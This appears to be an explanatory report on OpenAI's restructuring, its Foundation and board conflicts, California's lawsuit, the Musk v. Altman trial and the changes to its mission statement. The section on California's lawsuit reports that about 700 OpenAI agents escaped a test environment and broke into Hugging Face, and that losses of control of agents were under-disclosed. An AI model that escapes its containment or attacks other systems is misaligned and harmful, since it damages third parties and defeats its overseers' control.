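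The committee, which belongs to the Foundation, reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend the PBC's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors. The exact scope of the committee's powers depends on a board resolution of September 2024 that OpenAI had not published, and the memorandum does not guarantee the committee any staff or budget.

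Bonta also secured the right to 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a material reduction in its own Class N rights or a move out of California. The notice doesn't count until it includes all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay for any experts he hires to study it. He can't veto these changes, but the notice gives him time to ask a court to intervene. Senior people from the PBC must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware law doesn't require of a PBC.

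Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory". He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He overlooked the dismissal of Altman, but that dismissal failed, so it hardly helps OpenAI's case. Not For Private Gain was more moderate, calling the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but much better than the original plan, mainly because of the safety rules.

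### A fixed stake or everything above a cap

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. By late 2026 the Foundation's share was about 22.5%. A shareholder's percentage normally falls when a company issues new shares to others.

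In exchange, the charity lost its right to all profits above the cap. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually makes. OpenAI has never published the full terms of the caps, so the real amounts can't be calculated, but an invented example shows how the trade works. In this example, investors and employees could together have received at most $1 trillion, and the nonprofit's small earlier stake is left out.

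| Total that OpenAI ever pays out | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the charity when the total equals the cap divided by the share of the company that the charity does not own. With a $1 trillion cap, that is about $1.35 trillion for a 26% stake ($1 trillion divided by 0.74) and about $1.29 trillion for a 22.5% stake. The charity does better with the fixed stake below that total and would have done better with the cap above it. If the cap was going to rise over time, as The Economist reported in 2023, the break-even total would have been higher.

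So the new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI becomes an ordinary technology giant, and much worse if it builds AGI and earns what it predicted in 2019. On that forecast, the Foundation gave up most of what it could have expected. But it can sell some of its shares without waiting for AGI. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, emphasised this advantage as "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

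The warrant, a right to receive more shares later, is meant to make up part of the difference. It pays out if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the further the price has risen. The critics complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares were involved, and feared that the warrant would reward the Foundation for favouring speed when it is supposed to stop unsafe releases. A tax filing has since given some idea of the warrant's value. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

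These holdings made the OpenAI Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, The New York Times reported in December 2026. The Foundation has given away very little of its assets so far. It committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no timetable, and its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, adds that it approved $1 billion in grants in the last eight months of 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. A private foundation of this size would generally have to pay out about $8 billion a year. At the end of 2025, though, the Foundation had held its new shares for only two months, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

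### The boards after a year

When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance". It also created a conflict of interest, because the Foundation directors who had the power to dismiss the PBC's directors would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The memorandum addresses this conflict with annual training on the duties directors owe to each board, which the PBC's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

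Both attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Delaware asked for at least two such directors, including Kolter, while California asked that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI seems at first to have expected an existing director to leave the PBC's board, since it wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone.

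Instead it appointed a new director, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, who joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The appointment clearly met Delaware's condition. It met California's only if "current" means a director at the time of the deadline rather than at signing, but even OpenAI's critics accept that it was enough.

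In October 2026 those critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. Two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July, so nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on the company's board as well. The critics saw Christiano's appointment as a public relations move because it came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The timing is suspicious, but in November 2025 Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with expertise in safety, and Christiano fits that description better than almost anyone, though he has only one of the board's eleven votes.

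The *Report Card* also lists business dealings between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have a stake:

| Company | Its dealings with OpenAI | Who has an interest in it |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, the chip designer that OpenAI considered merging with in 2017 | A $20 billion contract, about two months after the memorandum | Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares |
| Helion, a fusion energy company | Talks about buying power | Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion |
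| Sierra, an AI company | Partner in one of OpenAI's business programmes | Taylor is its chief executive |

These dealings don't prove that OpenAI paid too much for anything. Silicon Valley investors like Altman have interests in most of the suppliers that could sell a lab chips and electricity. But the memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, with no interest that could compromise their judgement, and it lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. OpenAI counts both Taylor and D'Angelo as independent. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, to look into Altman's interests.

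On safety, the critics point out that OpenAI closed its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, by their count the fourth safety team it had closed in about two years. They are wrong, however, to say the memorandum requires the Foundation to give its safety committee proper staff and resources. It does require the PBC to provide the Foundation with any people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, so the Foundation's directors have the means to fix any staff shortage on the committee.

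### The plan to go public

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and later postponed it until 2027. Bracy and Orson Aguilar reported in the commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the company could be worth as much as $1 trillion. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. They wanted the SEC to delay the listing or impose conditions on it until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks of its structure to investors.

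Buyers might miss that the Class N stock would let the Foundation sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint the board. Investors would then own the whole company, while its directors answered to a charity with no financial stake in it. This arrangement helps the charity, which can sell shares to fund grants without losing control. But selling would weaken its protection against the two-thirds vote, because the buyers could use those shares to remove directors.

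Anthropic's investors accepted a similar arrangement in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic, but it elects only four of the company's seven directors. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, but nearly all of the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. The memorandum obliges directors to ignore that price when they judge whether a model is safe, but they would still know that stopping a major release could cost the charity billions of dollars.

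### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. The case concerns the July 2026 attack, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments and misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

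Bonta does not appear to invoke the memorandum in the suit. He reportedly claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it is a public nuisance. He could bring both claims against a company that had never been a charity. He filed in San Francisco Superior Court, where disputes under the memorandum must also go, but that is the usual court for a suit against a San Francisco company. The memorandum leaves both sides free to pursue other cases, so he has not given up the right to enforce it later.

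Bonta had practical reasons to rely on the Unfair Competition Law rather than the memorandum. The memorandum sets no fines, whereas the law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations. A claim under the memorandum would also have been harder to frame. Its most specific safety power is to stop a release, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The safety committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so Bonta could have asked what it knew about the earlier incidents. But he would have had to show that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties, not only that the company had been careless.

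OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the court finds against both the company and the Foundation, some of the penalties could come out of the charity's assets.

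## Musk v. Altman: the claims, the trial and the verdict

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 to hold it to its nonprofit purpose, which he said was why he had given it $38 million. The case tested whether a donor can enforce a lab's founding purpose when the attorney general chooses not to go to court. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims the same day. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

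### From 26 claims to three

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. By November the complaint had grown to 26 claims, and Zilis and Musk's AI company, xAI, had joined him as plaintiffs. The defendants included Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was also a defendant because he had not answered requests to join on Musk's side, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

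| Claim | What became of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft told investors not to fund rivals | The judge refused to act on it in March 2025, because xAI had little evidence beyond news articles. It was not part of the trial |
| Microsoft and OpenAI had overlapping boards | The judge dismissed it in March 2025, because the two people concerned had already left OpenAI's board |
| OpenAI did business with companies in which its leaders had a stake | The judge dismissed it in March 2025, because Musk and Zilis no longer belonged to OpenAI and Bonta had not authorised them to sue |
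| False advertising, and helping to commit fraud | The judge dismissed both in May 2025 |
| Microsoft interfered with Musk's contract | The judge threw it out in January 2026 |
| Fraud | The judge let it go forward in January 2026, but it was not among the claims the jury received |
| Breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and Microsoft's help with the breach | The jury heard these in April and May 2026 |

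The table draws on the March 2025 order, on Midpage's *Musk v. Altman* and on The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). Not having the fraud claim probably hurt Musk, because Brockman's journal was Musk's best evidence of intent to deceive. Without that claim, the journal mattered mainly to whether the jury believed Brockman.

In April 2025 Bonta declined to join the lawsuit. He was already dealing with OpenAI directly and reached his own settlement with it that October. Also in April, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to support Musk with a friend-of-the-court brief, an advisory filing that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig submitted for them. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew about the exit agreements.

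OpenAI countersued Musk that April, accusing him of using bad-faith tactics to slow it down for his own benefit. The jury did not have to decide this counterclaim.

### No injunction, but a trial

Musk had asked Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit during the case. To get such an order, he had to show he would probably win. She refused in March 2025, calling his chances on the charitable trust claim "a toss-up".

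Musk had no gift agreement, so his evidence consisted of emails and his later posts on X. The emails included his "Agree on all" of June 2015 and Altman's assurance in September 2017 that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of conditions on the gifts. But she also had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.

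In February 2025, a week after the hearing, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the offer undermined Musk's claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm.

Even so, she agreed with Musk on two points. She thought that if a trust existed, a charity would seriously harm the public by using tax-subsidised donations to become a for-profit. She also accepted that he could sue as the person who had created the trust, following what she called the modern trend in the law. This helped Musk because donors can rarely sue, but only if a trust existed.

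The judge offered a quick trial in the autumn of 2025 because the whole case might not have been ready until 2027 or 2028. That October, OpenAI asked her to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that there was no charitable trust and that Musk had no right to sue. She refused in January 2026. By then Musk no longer had to show that he would probably win, only that a jury could reasonably find for him. An evenly balanced case could meet that standard, and Brockman's journal had added to his evidence.

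### xAI and Musk's own position

Musk started xAI in March 2023, less than a year before he first sued. His lawyers told the court in late 2024 that xAI was a public benefit corporation, founded to carry out his commitment to open-source AI. But CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its public benefit status by May 2024, before Musk filed the federal case. He was therefore accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose after his own company had dropped a much weaker commitment. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX.

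Musk tried to keep xAI's business out of the trial. In the court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers ruled that xAI's structure and its competition with OpenAI were "highly relevant" to Musk's credibility and financial motives, though she would not allow a "mini-trial" about its articles of incorporation. Asked on the stand whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its chatbot, Grok, Musk answered "Partly". According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), the judge called the whole trial "a gigantic irony" while the jury was out of the room, because Musk was warning about the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company of his own.

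Hypocrisy does not by itself defeat a claim, because Musk's motives would not affect whether OpenAI had broken the terms of a trust. But a court can refuse to help a claimant who has behaved unconscionably in the same matter, a defence known as "unclean hands". OpenAI raised it over Musk's attempts to hire its employees for a rival AI business. The defendants had at one point listed 55 defences, according to the court's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Strike*.

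xAI had also brought a separate case accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Another judge dismissed it in June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of its former engineers to take them (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

### What Musk had to prove

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and more than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days. The court's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each to present their cases and Microsoft eight hours. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* explains the judge's instructions to the jury.

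| Claim | Against | What Musk had to prove | Main answer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation | He gave for a specific purpose, and they broke the terms | The gifts were for general support | Three years |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group | They had profited unfairly from what he gave | The gifts had no strings attached, and OpenAI had spent them years earlier | Two years |
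| Aiding the breach | Microsoft | It knowingly helped OpenAI break the trust | It knew of no conditions on the gifts | Three years |

The judge told the jury that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease can create a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general use cannot. Musk said he had given for a specific purpose, the safe development of open-source AI for the benefit of humanity, without enriching anyone. He pointed to messages from 2015 in which he said he wanted to discuss governance to avoid funding something that went in "the wrong direction". Altman had then promised a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus".

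The hospital example is hard to apply to OpenAI, which had only one project. Musk's stated purpose was close to OpenAI's entire mission, so his gift could be seen as specific, because the mission was specific, or as general, because it supported everything the charity did. Without a written agreement, OpenAI's reading that the gift was general seems more natural, especially since about a third of the money paid for office rent. But that reading would leave donors to any single-purpose charity with very little protection.

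Musk's lawyers said the breach came with Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023, which gave Microsoft more rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of the profits. They also pointed to the wealth of insiders, including Brockman's $30 billion stake. The defence replied that the Foundation's own stake was worth about $200 billion. This was a strong answer to the accusation that somebody had stolen the charity's money, but a weaker one to the complaint about openness, because a charity can become rich and still stop doing the work its donors funded.

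Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, told The American Lawyer (2026) that his whole theory was that Microsoft had been a responsible partner and got involved only after Musk had abandoned OpenAI. Nadella testified that Musk had never told him Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. If the jury had rejected this defence, Microsoft could have owed a large sum, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Musk's expert did not need to separate Microsoft's share of the wrong from OpenAI's.

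The jury did not hear some of the evidence most relevant to OpenAI's mission. The judge kept out the attorneys general's decisions not to oppose the restructuring, because nobody from either office would be there for cross-examination. She also excluded WilmerHale's findings on Altman's dismissal. She allowed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, to testify that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks, but not that AI might be catastrophic. She repeatedly reminded the lawyers that the trial was about a charitable trust, not AI safety.

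### When Musk knew

The time limit for each claim started when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. His charitable trust claim was too late if that happened before 5 August 2021, three years before he sued. The cutoff was 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which he did not sue until November 2024.

| Date | What Musk knew or did |
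|---|---|
| 2017 | He stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million |
| 2019 | He received a term sheet for the capped-profit company and learned of Microsoft's $1 billion |
| September 2020 | He tweeted that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft" and stopped paying its rent |
| Late 2022 | By his account, he realised from Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment that OpenAI had broken the trust |
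| 2023 | He hired lawyers to investigate his claims |
| August 2024 | He filed the federal lawsuit |

Cohen returned to the 2020 tweet repeatedly. If Musk already knew enough to sue Microsoft when he wrote it, he sued about 14 months too late. His earlier state filing, in February 2024, would not have saved the charitable trust claim, because it came five months after the three-year deadline.

Musk answered that the early deals had not broken the trust. He testified that a company with capped profits "hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal". He also relied on reassurances from Altman, who told him in 2019 that investors understood they should never expect a profit, and texted him after the tweet that OpenAI was staying on its mission as a nonprofit (Subburam, 2026, *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*). Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, called the 2023 deal a "horse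 of a different color".

This argument has some merit, because people who complain and receive a reassuring answer may reasonably wait before going to court, and the 2023 deal was ten times the size of the first. But Musk's lawyers also argued that OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" since 2019, moving its staff and intellectual property into the company. The better they proved that, the harder it became to explain why Musk had noticed nothing wrong until late 2022. The defence's case was awkward too, since it told the jury both that Musk had known of the wrong for years and that nobody had done anything wrong.

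### The verdict

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and reached a unanimous verdict by 10:23, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They found that the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims had both been filed too late. After that finding, the jurors had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form, according to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. They therefore never considered whether a trust existed, whether Microsoft had helped to breach it, or whether Musk had unclean hands.

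The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion. She adopted its finding, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed all three claims.

Both sides then overstated the verdict. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said it confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but the jury had not decided that either. Time limits are also more than a technicality, because a donor who objects promptly lets a charity change course before others rely on its new structure. OpenAI had raised billions of dollars from other people after 2019.

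### The remedies Musk wanted

Musk asked for up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity, the Foundation, which was also a defendant. This made it harder to argue that he was suing to enrich himself, though a weakened OpenAI would still have helped his company xAI.

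The sum rested on an estimate by his expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. Wazzan considered Musk's share of the early funding, his nonfinancial help, the stake proposed for him in the company the founders planned in 2017, and his stake in xAI. The last two are strange measures of a gift to a charity, because they show what Musk might have owned if he had been an investor. The judge allowed this evidence to be used in the jury's phase of the trial, ruling that the objections concerned how convincing it was. She would have decided the remedies herself, and the verdict interrupted a hearing about them.

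### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult, because the date he learned of his claims is a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

The jury was advisory, which is rare and may complicate Musk's appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the Ninth Circuit would have to examine the judge's own decision. Subburam expects Musk to argue that Altman's reassurances reasonably misled him, and notes that the judge had earlier thought this question uncertain enough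 for a trial.

The Ninth Circuit had not ruled on Musk's appeal by early December 2026. Philanthropy Roundtable regards the question of donor intent as unresolved, and it will remain unresolved if Musk loses again because he sued too late. If he wins, a court may still have to decide whether a few emails and $38 million in donations created a trust.

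## How the stated missions changed, and competing explanations

The jury in Musk's case did not have to decide what OpenAI's mission was. OpenAI has described its mission in its tax returns since 2016. Over nine returns, it dropped a pledge to share its plans openly, a claim that it had no need for financial return, and every mention of safety. People who have followed the company mainly attribute its changes to the cost of compute, the founders' interest in money or control, the stake staff and investors gained in its growth, or sincere changes of mind.

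### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

American charities briefly describe their mission on their annual tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. Tax data on the website Siviq confirm the wording he quotes for 2016 and 2018, and OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* confirms it for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. His comparison is the only source for the other three rows of the table.

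| Tax year | Pledge to "openly share our plans and capabilities" | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "Safely" | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| 2018 | Removed | Yes | No | None |
| 2019 | No | Yes | No | None |
| 2020 | No | Yes | No | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
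| 2021 | No | Yes | No | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | No | Yes | Added | None of substance |
| 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2024 | No | Removed | Removed | The whole statement becomes "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The mission statement in OpenAI's tax return for 2024 contained no safety language, as Fortune (2026) reported. All the earlier returns had some, but the word "safely" appeared only in those for 2022 and 2023, not in every one as Fortune said. In the others, OpenAI wrote of "safe AI technology".

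A less noticed change that year was the removal of OpenAI's goal, stated since 2016, that the benefits of AI be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". AI could benefit "all of humanity" even if most people gained only a little and a few gained enormously.

The short statement comes from OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, so for more than seven years OpenAI had one mission on its website and a longer one in its tax returns. ABC News reported that in 2024, before the short version appeared in the returns, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the mission had remained constant although how OpenAI pursued it had changed. On its website, OpenAI presents the short version as the mission of the nonprofit it founded in 2015, though its founding announcement was about "digital intelligence". Taylor (2026) repeated the short version in March in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. OpenAI does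 not seem to have given a separate reason for dropping "safely".

The word "safely" still appears elsewhere in the 2024 return. In describing the year's work, OpenAI said it had set up its Safety and Security Committee because of the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity".

An earlier deletion from this part of the return is more significant. In its return for 2022, OpenAI wrote that its related companies had to follow principles of safety and broad benefit "unencumbered by profit incentives". This was already hard to believe, because OpenAI disclosed in the same return that four of its directors, officers and best-paid staff held interests in a related company's future profits. In its return for 2023, OpenAI wrote only that the companies were "legally bound to pursue" the mission. Altman signed that return on 13 November 2024, six weeks before OpenAI announced its plan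 to end the nonprofit's control.

Google DeepMind's official mission is now to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which omits the founders' plan to use general intelligence to solve the world's other problems. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Both texts, which Lévesque quotes, are about as short as OpenAI's, but only OpenAI's lacks a word like "safely" or "responsibly".

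### The 2026 study of OpenAI's public language

A mission statement is a few dozen words at most, but *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) covers nearly everything OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, a total of 424 news and research articles. The researchers also searched 180 research publications by OpenAI's staff, many with outside co-authors, and closely read 30 that used the word "ethics" or a variant of it.

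They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and tracked how often each concept appeared each year. They then used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings and checked the results by reading the relevant articles. The table gives some of their counts for the website.

| Concept | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
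| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles contained any form of the word "ethics", and most of those contained it once. The article with the most uses announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Ethics terms were more common in the research publications, appearing in 17% of them, and two of the three papers with the most uses had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

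Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI came to discuss ethics in terms of safety and alignment. They think this favours technical staff and sidelines questions of justice and the people AI affects. They also accuse OpenAI of ethics-washing, or using talk of ethics to protect its reputation without accepting any real constraint.

The counts show that safety and risk terms dominate OpenAI's website, but not that ethics terms declined as safety terms spread. OpenAI had hardly used ethics terms in the first place. The count was zero from 2015 to 2018 and highest in 2024. It is also odd to accuse a company of ethics-washing when it almost never mentions ethics. The accusation would have to be that OpenAI uses "safety" in this way, and showing that would require comparing its words with its actions.

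The counts are also raw totals. The count for safety terms was 29 times as high in 2024 as in 2021, but the study does not adjust for how much more OpenAI published. Comparing words within the same year avoids this problem. Words also change meaning, as the researchers noticed with "policy". It peaked at 143 uses in 2017, mostly because in reinforcement learning a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. By 2023 it usually meant something like a usage policy. The study covers only OpenAI, so it can't show whether other AI companies write differently.

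### What a change of wording can show about conduct

OpenAI used safety terms on its website more often in 2024 than in any other year, but it also closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams that year. A word count is therefore a poor measure of how much safety work a company does.

The tax returns are a little more informative because they have some legal weight. Willison points out that the IRS can use the mission statement to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. But the certificate of incorporation governs OpenAI's nonprofit, so deleting a phrase from the return does not release it from any duty, though it does leave critics with one less sentence to quote.

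OpenAI changed its conduct on openness and money before it changed its wording. It withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 and signed the first tax return without the sharing pledge that November. It took on investors in 2019 but kept describing its mission as free of any need for financial return through its tax return for 2023. Someone who relied on the tax returns would have learned of the commercial turn more than six years late. In OpenAI's defence, the phrase could describe the nonprofit alone, which by 2024 had one employee, received $4,433 in contributions and was under no pressure to make a profit.

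The deletion of "safely" is an exception to this pattern, because OpenAI accepted a new legal duty on safety at about the same time. Altman signed the return that omitted the word on 17 November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI had signed its memorandum with California's attorney general. Not For Private Gain (2026) lists 20 concessions in the agreements with California and Delaware. It describes one as the most important: on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission.

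The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI has closed four safety teams since removing safety from its mission. But two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, while the mission statement still included "safely". Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University who noticed the deletion while reviewing the return, connects it with OpenAI's transformation into a business focused on profit. The two happened within weeks of each other, but this alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

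The wording could still matter if the directors ever disagree about a dangerous model, because the memorandum requires them to follow the mission, and the mission no longer mentions safety. The directors could reasonably argue that "safely" is redundant, since an AGI that harmed people would not benefit all of humanity. But a director who wanted to accept some risk to deliver the benefits sooner could argue for that more easily under the new text.

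The new statement also depends entirely on the term AGI. Fletcher and Khan call companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" because these definitions influence what outsiders measure and which problems a company can put off. OpenAI's earlier statements covered "digital intelligence" or "general-purpose" AI, which include today's chatbots. In principle, OpenAI could now argue that its mission barely applies to any product short of AGI. Taylor does not take this view. He discusses the mission in terms of how AI is already changing work, education and health care.

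### The cost of compute

OpenAI says it changed its structure because developing AI became too expensive for a charity. If this is right, nonprofit labs would be expected to turn to investors when they try to build the largest models, and labs that don't build such models should be able to remain nonprofits.

OpenAI's accounts from just before the change support this. Its cloud computing bill rose from $2.3 million in 2016 to $7.9 million in 2017. In 2018 its total spending rose by 80% to $51.5 million, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. It spent $1.6 million more than it took in that year and ended it with net assets of $2.2 million, about two weeks' spending. It announced the capped-profit company in March 2019. AI2 and EleutherAI, which gave up competing on size, are still nonprofits.

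Universities had the same problem. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025), a review essay on AI and international law, cites research showing that companies' models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. That year the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

The restructuring plan of December 2024 is the best evidence against explaining the changes by the need for compute. OpenAI proposed to give investors conventional shares and end the nonprofit's control, but SoftBank still agreed to invest after OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI wanted investors to pay for compute, but it had exaggerated how much the charity had to give up to get them. The need for compute also can't explain why OpenAI deleted "safely" from its mission statement, since the deletion saved no money.

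### The founders' interest in money or control

Musk accuses Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a source of personal wealth. Brockman and Sutskever had a similar worry about Musk in 2017, though it was more about control than greed. If these motives explain the changes in structure, each change should leave the founders richer or harder to remove.

Brockman is the strongest example. He asked himself in 2017 what would take him to $1 billion, and by the time of the trial he had a stake worth almost $30 billion. Altman's interests are less direct. The *OpenAI Report Card* says he has personal stakes totaling more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These stakes give him a reason to want OpenAI to grow and buy more, whatever he believes about its mission.

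DeepMind's history is harder to explain by greed. Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook, and he and his co-founders then spent years asking Google for a structure in which nobody would own the lab. Their lab still ended up making Google's products. But they did want control over AGI, as Musk did, probably because each trusted himself with it more than he trusted his rivals. A founder who sincerely believes this will behave much like one who simply wants power, so evidence that a founder sought control rarely shows which motive he had.

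### Staff and investors with a stake in growth

The law professor Roberto Tallarita has warned of "amoral drift" in AI companies, meaning that an unusual structure may not hold back the profit motive for long once many people stand to gain from growth, even if the founders were sincere. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz had a similar doubt about the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023. If this explanation is right, resistance to the mission should grow with the size of people's stakes and be strongest when somebody tries to put the mission first.

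This explanation fits the failed dismissal of Altman well, since almost all the staff threatened to leave while a sale of their shares was in doubt. According to OpenAI's tax return for 2022, its company first granted staff interests in its profits in 2019, and people generally had to keep working there to earn them in full. So by the time of the crisis, OpenAI had spent four years giving its staff, who could destroy it by leaving, a strong reason to want it to keep growing.

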